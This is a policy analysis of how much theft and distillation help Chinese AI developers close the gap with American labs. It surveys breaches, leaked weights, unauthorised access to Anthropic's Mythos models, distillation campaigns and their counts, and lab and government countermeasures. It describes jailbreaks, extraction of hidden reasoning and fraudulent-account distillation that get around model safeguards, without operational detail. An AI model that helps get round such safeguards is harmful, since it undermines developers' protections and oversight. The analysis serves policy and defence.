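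After the break-in, Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. The executives may have been right that this hacker was a private individual, but a state attacker could presumably have done the same, and a forum for research discussions is a good place to look for algorithmic secrets.

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent its employees phishing emails (messages that trick people into opening harmful files or giving up passwords). The senders attached malware and posed as ChatGPT users who needed help. OpenAI said its defences had stopped the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes. The report is good evidence that hackers in China have targeted a frontier lab, though we know about this attempt because it failed.

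Model weights have leaked at least twice, both times after the developer had shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of one of the French company's models. Anyone, including Chinese developers, could download both. The LLaMA leak probably reduced the American lead little in the long run, because Meta published the weights of the next version itself a few months later.

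Some alleged thefts have nothing to do with China. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. Even if every allegation were true, the secrets would have moved between two American labs, which would not directly reduce the American lead over China, though secrets are easier for others to steal when two companies hold them.

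Labs also lose information by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The code showed competitors how Anthropic had built the software around its model, but did not include the model's weights. No attacker was involved, so the defences against hackers and spies in RAND's higher security levels would have done little to prevent it.

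Around the same time, hackers breached Mercor, a company that hires experts to write and check training material for several leading labs. They got in through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool that other hackers had tampered with. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. RAND had this route through suppliers in mind when it noted how labs get their data. A lab's instructions to its experts can reveal what it is trying to teach its next model, and the experts' answers are expensive to reproduce. The hackers appear to have been criminals after money, and nobody has shown that the material reached China. But they might sell it to a buyer there, which is one reason a lab cannot treat theft by criminals and theft by states as separate problems.

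### Unauthorised use of Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and limited it to selected companies because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside vendors.

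No public evidence connects the group with China. Its members could query the model but did not have the weights. Anthropic could cut them off once it identified the accounts they were using, whereas a thief who copies the weights can keep using them indefinitely.

The episode still counts against relying on limited release to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands. Every company with access has its own employees, contractors and passwords. If each of 50 partners had a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one did. A lab can reduce the risk by admitting fewer partners, but then fewer companies can use the model to find flaws in their own software.

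### The June 2026 suspension

Two months later, suspicion did fall on China. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered a smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic cut off everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

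In its statement that day, Anthropic mentioned only a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards with carefully chosen prompts, which researchers at Amazon had reportedly found. The security executive Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the report, said the prompts produced output that could help someone find software flaws and begin writing code to exploit them. According to David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and imposed the restriction only when Dario Amodei refused. Anthropic called the problem narrow and argued applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

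The next day, Semafor reported an additional reason for the export limits. One unnamed person said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026), which relayed the report. Anthropic said the government had not raised China with the company.

Both accounts could be accurate, since officials may have had intelligence they did not want to share with the company. But a single anonymous source describing a suspicion is weak evidence, and no one has publicly confirmed it. The suspension had ended by August, when Anthropic was again offering Mythos 5 to outsiders.

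If the suspicion was correct, the group could have used Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in other companies' software or collected its answers for distillation, but it would not have had the weights. A security failure would also have helped cause an unusually harsh restriction, which took the models away from both American and foreign customers. A lab that wants to avoid government restrictions therefore has a selfish reason to improve its security, and opponents of regulation have a reason to want it to.

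### The cases compared

| Case | What was taken | By whom | Link to China | Use by the taker or others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips, data centres and their software | Linwei Ding, an employee | Shown for companies, not for the government | Pitches to investors; no working system shown |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Details of AI designs from staff discussions | Unnamed hacker | None shown | None shown |
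| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA weights | Unknown leaker | None shown | Wide public use |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed copy of a model's weights | A customer's employee | None shown | Public use |
| OpenAI phishing, reported 2024 | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Suspected China-based group | Suspected | None |
| xAI, 2025 | Material on Grok (alleged) | Former engineer (alleged) | None alleged | None shown |
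| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code of an application | Nobody; Anthropic published it by mistake | None | Open to any competitor |
| Mercor, 2026 | Company data, possibly including labs' training material | Criminal hackers | None shown | None shown |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Use of the model, without its weights | Members of a private forum | None shown | Regular use for about two weeks |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Use of the model (suspected) | Unnamed group | Suspected by officials, according to one source | None shown |

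Only the Ding case has a proven link to China, and nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer built a better model with anything on the list. Judging by the public record alone, theft has so far done very little to shorten the American lead.

### How much the silence proves

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. The leaks from Meta and Mistral are arguably exceptions, though they involved weights that the developers had already shared. Since then, no lab or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier lab's closely held weights.

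No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model, but how reassuring that is depends on how often such a theft would become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has stolen one. If four in five such thefts would be public by now, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent. If only one in five would be public, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent.

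For thefts by a competent state, the true figure is probably nearer to one in five, or lower, because the lab has to notice the theft and somebody has to make it public. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 break-in for more than a year, and we know of it because people talked to a newspaper. Mahmood's sources describe similar pressure not to disclose weaknesses. An intelligence agency that discovers a theft may also prefer to keep it secret so that it can go on watching the thief.

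The law does little to bring thefts to light. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, and the report goes to the state rather than to the public. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors, though the Attorney General can delay the disclosure for national security reasons. Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026. Once a lab is listed, the absence of a disclosed theft should be somewhat stronger evidence than it is now that no major theft has occurred.

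The thefts we know about also tend to involve careless or talkative people. Ding pitched his company to investors, joined a start-up programme and applied for government support, relying each time on his knowledge of Google's systems. Whoever took the weights from Meta posted them online. A trained spy would do none of this, so we can learn more about amateurs than about intelligence services from the cases in the table.

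The lack of public reports that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model is quite good evidence that criminals and activists don't have them, though a state might. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and an activist would probably publish them. Either would be hard to keep quiet for long.

A lack of public reports is also stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If each theft had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of all ten staying hidden in a series of ten would be about 11 per cent. This counts somewhat against the idea that Chinese agents break into American labs all the time. It counts less against Marc Andreessen's claim that China downloads the labs' research every night, because all those downloads might rely on a single undiscovered breach.

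Indirect signs could also reveal a theft that nobody has reported. If Chinese developers had the weights of the best American models, they could run them or train them further, and we would expect some of their own models to catch up suddenly. China's best models were still months behind in late 2026. Several Chinese developers have also allegedly opened large numbers of accounts with American labs to collect their models' answers and train on them, a method called distillation. They would have little reason to do this if they had stolen the weights, which suggests that they lack regular access to them.

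This is weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model from commercial developers because every additional person who knew about the theft could expose it. The United States would then still lead in published models, but the Chinese government would already have a better model than any Chinese company sells.

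## Copying models through their public services

There is far more public evidence that Chinese developers distil American models than that anyone in China has stolen one. American companies and agencies have named the developers and in several cases counted their exchanges with the models. But nobody has shown how much distillation improves the Chinese models, and people who train models for a living disagree about how much it does.

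### Where a stronger model's answers help

Developers train a language model in two phases, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good solutions to problems. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts hard problems and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed.

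*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a distiller can use someone else's model in this process: to write new training examples, supply step-by-step reasoning to imitate, weed out bad data, and mark the student model's answers. All four save labour. They also save compute, because American data centres do the work and the Chinese developer can keep its scarce chips for training.

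The developer still has to do the pre-training itself. It also has to do most of the reinforcement learning, because a model learns best from its own attempts. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. Distillation therefore mainly shortens data preparation and the early part of post-training.

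Distillers want the teacher's reasoning more than its final answers, so many American labs hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary at most. Anthropic measured the effect of this, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese press report by 许. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. With summaries it scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the reasoning lowered the score by 8.6 points, but the student was still fairly good. We cannot tell from these two scores how the student would have done without Claude, which we would need to know to settle the larger dispute.

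### What the companies found

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there go through resellers. These resellers run large networks of accounts under false identities and replace the ones that labs close. They also serve ordinary customers, whose requests make the distillers harder to identify.

In February 2026, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company identified the developers from technical records, which in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the collection was still under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

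The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, Just Security reports. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

The campaigns then grew. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings up to September. Operators linked to Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three developers. They peaked at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI also fed their own users' conversations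 into Claude and trained on its replies. Some conversations contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies.

Lambert estimates the volume of data by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies his assumption to each developer, including Alibaba, whose campaign came after his estimate.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | When reported | Approximate tokens |
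|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | February 2026 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | February 2026 | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | February 2026 | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | September 2026 | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. MiniMax therefore collected enough for a generous fine-tuning set. DeepSeek collected less than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates it used to fine-tune R1, and Lambert expects the data to have had a negligible effect on its next model. CNAS points out that even a third of the February total would be far more than 6.4 billion tokens, but the three developers did not take equal shares.

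The number of exchanges is only a rough measure of how much the copying helped. Lambert notes that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. The developers also probably collected more than the table shows, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

### The "critical core" claim

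In September, American security agencies went further than the companies. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of how these firms develop models and says the Chinese government probably knows about it. The agencies base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of how hard the firms tried but not of how much they gained.

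Some of the details also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. At most four of the twelve, all versions of GPT-4, were available before R1.

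Later versions of V3 and R1 could explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could have supplied data for V3.2. But neither could have contributed to either version of R1, and Sonnet 4.5 was released after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have listed everything DeepSeek collected over a year or more under the names of its two best-known models.

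This matters because R1 persuaded many people that China could nearly match America with far less money. The agencies' list is poor evidence that distillation made R1 possible, because it omits o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI was selling when DeepSeek built R1 and the most obvious one to distill. DeepSeek may still have distilled o1 or GPT-4o, since the agencies say its campaign had begun by late 2024. The agencies also rightly note that the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training V3 leaves out the cost of acquiring data.

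The agencies' claim about Moonshot AI has a similar problem. They say the company used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to be K3's teacher. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, and K3 was already topping a coding ranking in July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does mention a case of someone distilling a model of that class. The data could have gone into a last round of training for K3 or into a later model.

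The list for Moonshot AI also includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Moonshot could use it without false accounts, so the agencies seem to have mixed permitted sources with unauthorised ones.

These errors are a reason not to accept "critical core" on the agencies' authority alone. They do not disprove the campaigns, which the companies reported separately, and the agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish.

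### How much difference it makes

CNAS's main argument that distillation has a large effect is that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market keep doing it, which would be a serious mistake if it were not worthwhile. That is good evidence that distillation is worth what it costs, but it may not cost much. Representative Pat Harrigan, quoted in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), thinks rivals can follow America for 5 to 10 per cent of what it spends. If distillation is that cheap, even a modest improvement in a company's models would justify it.

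CNAS also expects the gains to spread and accumulate. Once one Chinese developer has trained an open-weight model on Claude's answers, others can distil that model without using an American service. A model improved by distillation can also solve more of the problems it is given in reinforcement learning, and developers can use its successful solutions to train the next model.

Lambert agrees that the effect can sometimes be large. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where American labs are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of worked answers. The developer still has to go through a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning after that. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and a smaller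 open-weight model sometimes works better. He does not consider distillation from Claude a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. His figures measure the amount of data, not how much the student model improves, and he doubts that anyone could easily express the benefit as months of lead.

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, also thinks people have overstated the effect. In his view, distilled reasoning gives reinforcement learning a starting point, but a developer can instead have the model generate many attempts at a problem and train it on the good ones, though this takes more compute. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate. That version worked, though it was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly.

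Millidge compares Chinese distillation with the way Western labs pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs could pay experts too, but a model's answers are cheaper. Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, reports in his newsletter Interconnected that China has no mature industry supplying such data, and that one lab found local vendors' work too poor to use.

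CNAS treats this gap as a sign that Chinese labs depend on distillation. Xu expects a cut-off to set them back only temporarily, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chip-making machines. Both could be right, but a temporary setback could still matter a good deal when the whole lead is six to nine months, since even a three-month setback would lengthen it by a third or more.

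Xu also argued that labs inside large Chinese technology companies have plenty of their own data, so they need distillation less than independent labs do. He noted that Anthropic had not caught any of them doing it. A few months later, Anthropic reported Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, which counts against that part of his argument.

The most worrying case is probably Zhipu's. In September, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The model was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

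Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing its own. We do not know how well Zhipu would have done without those American models. The agencies say one of them was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability CNAS mentions alongside that of Mythos. A lab that withholds a dangerous model therefore gains little protection if a competitor sells a similar one.

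A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but CNAS explains that researchers have neither the base model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are ambiguous too. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming is easier to distil or because Chinese developers concentrate on skills they can sell.

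Better evidence may come from the defences American labs introduced this autumn. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, the next models these six firms train should fall further behind. If Lambert and Millidge are right, little should change. It is too early to tell, and the result may be unclear because distillers can switch to models with weaker protection.

For now, distillation looks like a real help to several Chinese developers, especially in coding, using software tools and hacking. The agencies assert a larger effect. The evidence seems closer to the view of Toner, who thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor in China's progress.

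### Interests on each side

Anthropic has commercial reasons to stress distillation. It competes with cheap Chinese models, and it uses distillation to argue for tighter chip controls, as *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July. Anthropic argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show that the controls are failing, because that progress depends in significant part on copying, and copying on this scale itself takes advanced chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also notes that a distiller's results depend partly on the compute it has for training.

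However, distillers are also paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, from trillions of tokens of traffic, by turning them away. This suggests that Anthropic considers the problem serious, though a company could also do so just to hold back its competitors.

American developers also do some of this copying. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* recounts that a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly". Writers, artists and media companies are also suing American labs for training on their work without permission. Willison (2026) quotes the analyst Ben Thompson's proposal that the law explicitly allow developers to collect training data and, in return, bar American companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service.

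Lambert would rather call the Chinese campaigns jailbreaking or abuse of access, because deception, not the training method, distinguishes them from ordinary distillation. He worries that rules against distillation would hurt Chinese firms less than American academics and small companies, which use it constantly. He and Millidge both have an interest in the question because they have worked on models trained partly on other models' outputs.

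Beijing warned of countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the White House's policy as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. That may well be one motive, but Anthropic's counts could still be accurate.

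### Is this weak lab security?

Labs can do a lot to stop distillation, but little of it involves guarding the weights. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company restricts access to Claude's reasoning, screens out attempts to extract it, and closes or limits accounts.

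OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes similar layers of defence. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that honest customers also lose access to the reasoning, which often shows the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

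If a lab blocked 90 per cent of the exchanges in a campaign as big as Alibaba's, about 15 million would still get through, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three developers in February. Developers can also buy old conversations from resellers that recorded them, and Martindale considers this harder to stop than direct collection.

It makes sense to count distillation separately from weak lab security, because checks on customers would not stop a spy from taking the weights. Hidden reasoning is the hardest case to classify, because the lab tried to keep it secret and the distiller got around the protection. That is a security failure in the ordinary sense, but the remedy is still to change what the service reveals and to whom.

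Whether weak security is China's main channel can depend on whether we count distillation as weak security. Suppose, with invented figures, that China gains three months from foreign chips, two from distillation and one and a half from stolen weights and secrets. Theft is the smallest of the three channels if we count distillation separately, but if we count both as weak security, together they become the largest channel, at three and a half months. Locked-down networks and vetted staff would then address only the theft, which is less than half of that gain, while reducing distillation would require customer checks and limits on access.

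People who say that China is stealing American AI often mean both distillation and theft from the labs. The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap, but they were describing distillation. Whatever part of China's progress is due to distillation can't also be attributed to theft.

Distillation also means that some safety rules shrink the American lead by less. If a rule delays a model's public release by a month, a Chinese developer that needs the model's answers to train its own model must wait a month too. The delay therefore shrinks the lead over that developer by less than the lead over one working independently.

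### Washington's response

On 23 April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The Next Web reports that the government promised to share intelligence about these campaigns with American companies. Defense One (2026) adds that it would develop best practices and look for ways to hold those responsible to account. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who signed the memorandum, said the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). His assessment was more cautious than the one the agencies gave in September.

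A distilled model sometimes outperforms the model whose outputs it was trained on. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

Congress has been slower to act. H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April. It would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

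A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by firms from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define distillation attacks and distinguish them from the ordinary sharing that Lambert wants to protect. Harrigan, one of the bill's sponsors, fears that China is deliberately staying a few months behind while America pays for the research, and will overtake America later.

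Labs also want to share information about suspicious accounts, because distillers spread their requests over several companies and each company sees only part of a campaign. CNAS says uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law slows this down, and wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify what companies may share.

Some in Washington favour putting the distillers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American technology. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government had not listed any firm for distillation by October. Listing them might not achieve much, because the department does not treat online access to a model as something it controls. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons, yet the agencies say it had collected billions of tokens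 from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers to bar American companies from serving such firms at all, although labs would still have to identify them among their customers.

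## How many months stolen weights or methods would save

If Chinese spies copied the best American model today, they would save China at most the time its own developers need to build one as good. If the American lead is three months, the theft would save about three months. The stolen model would become less useful as Chinese developers improved their own. After two months, China's own models would be only a month behind the stolen one, and after three there would be little reason to use it.

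### The lead in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a public closed model scored at least as well as a given open-weight model on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had 368.

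This lag grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130.

The time saved therefore depends on the date of the theft. If Chinese developers take 64 to 95 days to match a new American model, as Moonshot AI did with its last two releases, stealing Fable 5.2 on the day it came out, 9 November, would have saved all of that time, while stealing it on 3 December would have saved only six to ten weeks.

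The lead may be longer than such indexes suggest. An earlier LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to what a thief would gain.

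In cybersecurity, the gap is about twice Raschka's figure. Barry's report for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, roughly matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. The leading models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

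### What a thief could have done with Mythos Preview

A spy agency that stole Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had only about five months before any hacker could download a rough equivalent, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests.

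Those five months might have been very valuable. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and an attacker with the same model could have found many of them first. A hidden foothold in a telephone network or a power company can last for years, long after the model that helped create it is out of date. Counting months therefore understates what a thief can gain from a model that is good at hacking.

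### Why an unreleased model is worth more

Raschka's figures cover only released models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic has now published enough to estimate how much earlier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed how the company's models had improved since 2023, in reply to similar figures from OpenAI. A Chinese press report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists scores for three unreleased Anthropic models.

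| Claude model | Date | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 186.3 |

In September, Anthropic already had a better model than the one it released in November. The score rose 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or 1.9 points a month. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model represents about three and a half months of progress.

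The internal model's lead over released models comes on top of the two or three months that Chinese developers need to match a new release, so stealing it would save around six months, about twice as much as stealing a released model. This estimate is rough because the pace of progress changes and a few points may be harder to gain near the top of the index. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, and if the best of these is a month ahead of their published ones, the theft would save a month less.

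### Chips and people

A thief would need few chips to run a stolen model. Two standard servers with eight Nvidia H200s each have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, more than enough for a model as large as Kimi K3. A five-terabyte model would need about five such servers, and any large Chinese technology company could spare that many.

A thief could do some hacking with only a few copies of a stolen model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Giving the stolen model to millions of office workers, or using it for AI research, would take far more chips, so China's smaller supply would limit the gain.

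A shortage of skilled people would hold China back less than it would most thieves. Moonshot AI and its competitors already run models with trillions of parameters, so their engineers would know how to divide a stolen one across many chips and fix what goes wrong. They would still have to write software to run an unfamiliar design, perhaps without documentation, and adapt it to chips different from the lab's. An intelligence service would probably need their help to run a stolen model.

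These engineers could also use the stolen model to generate training data for Chinese models. Running it on their own servers, they could collect as many answers as their chips allow, along with the full reasoning that American labs now hide from customers, and no lab could close their account. The data would remain useful after the stolen model was out of date, so the theft could be worth somewhat more than the model's lead over Chinese models at the time it was stolen.

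### Methods pay off later and for longer

A stolen method can improve one model after another, but three months is a reasonable minimum wait for the first benefit. Epoch AI guesses that a training run takes that long, and the thief also has to test whether the method works with its own data and software.

An invented example shows how much timing matters. Suppose one thief steals weights that are six months ahead of its own best model and needs one month to get them running. A second thief steals a training method worth five months of progress, needs four months to train a model with it, and would have discovered it on its own after 16 months. The table gives each thief's gain over what it would have had without the theft.

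| Months after the theft | Gain from the weights | Gain from the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | None |
| 3 | 3 months | None |
| 5 | 1 month | 5 months |
| 6 | None | 5 months |
| 12 | None | 5 months |
| 16 | None | None |

Stolen weights help more for the first few months, and a stolen method helps more over the following year. Averaged over the 16 months, the weights put the thief less than a month ahead of where it would have been, and the method nearly four. A country preparing for a crisis next month should want the weights, but one that wants to catch up in AI should want the method, unless it can keep stealing new weights as they appear.

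A good stolen method could plausibly save five months. A method that doubles efficiency saves about four to seven months by Scott Alexander's conversion of compute into time. But most secrets probably raise efficiency by far less than that, and many will not work at all in another lab's system.

The research behind Mythos Preview may include a valuable discovery. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the model's sudden improvement, quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic withheld the details because they were sensitive. If a single discovery had produced the whole jump, it would have been worth about six months to a rival able to use it. The essay says Anthropic probably increased its training compute as well, so any one discovery was presumably worth less, and there may have been several.

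### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Kaplan's article strengthens the case that methods are worth stealing. According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

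China has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could complete it in three months. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies have the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, so the run would occupy little more than 1 per cent of them. Export controls therefore cannot stop a large Chinese developer from training a model of this size. If it still cannot train one as good as Claude, it must lack something else, such as methods, data or experimental results, all of which a thief could take.

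backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, draws a similar conclusion about international agreements. Some proposals would let developers publish their methods safely, because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10^26 operations are enough, many more clusters would need watching. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the year's models, and that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. At ten times the compute, a run would occupy more than a tenth of China's chips, which no single developer could easily assemble.

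Chips still matter a great deal, however. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. An American lab might test a hundred ideas to find three that work. A rival with fewer chips can test fewer, but if it steals the results, it can use those three without testing the other 97. American labs use their extra chips to find better methods, so having more chips protects them less if those methods leak.

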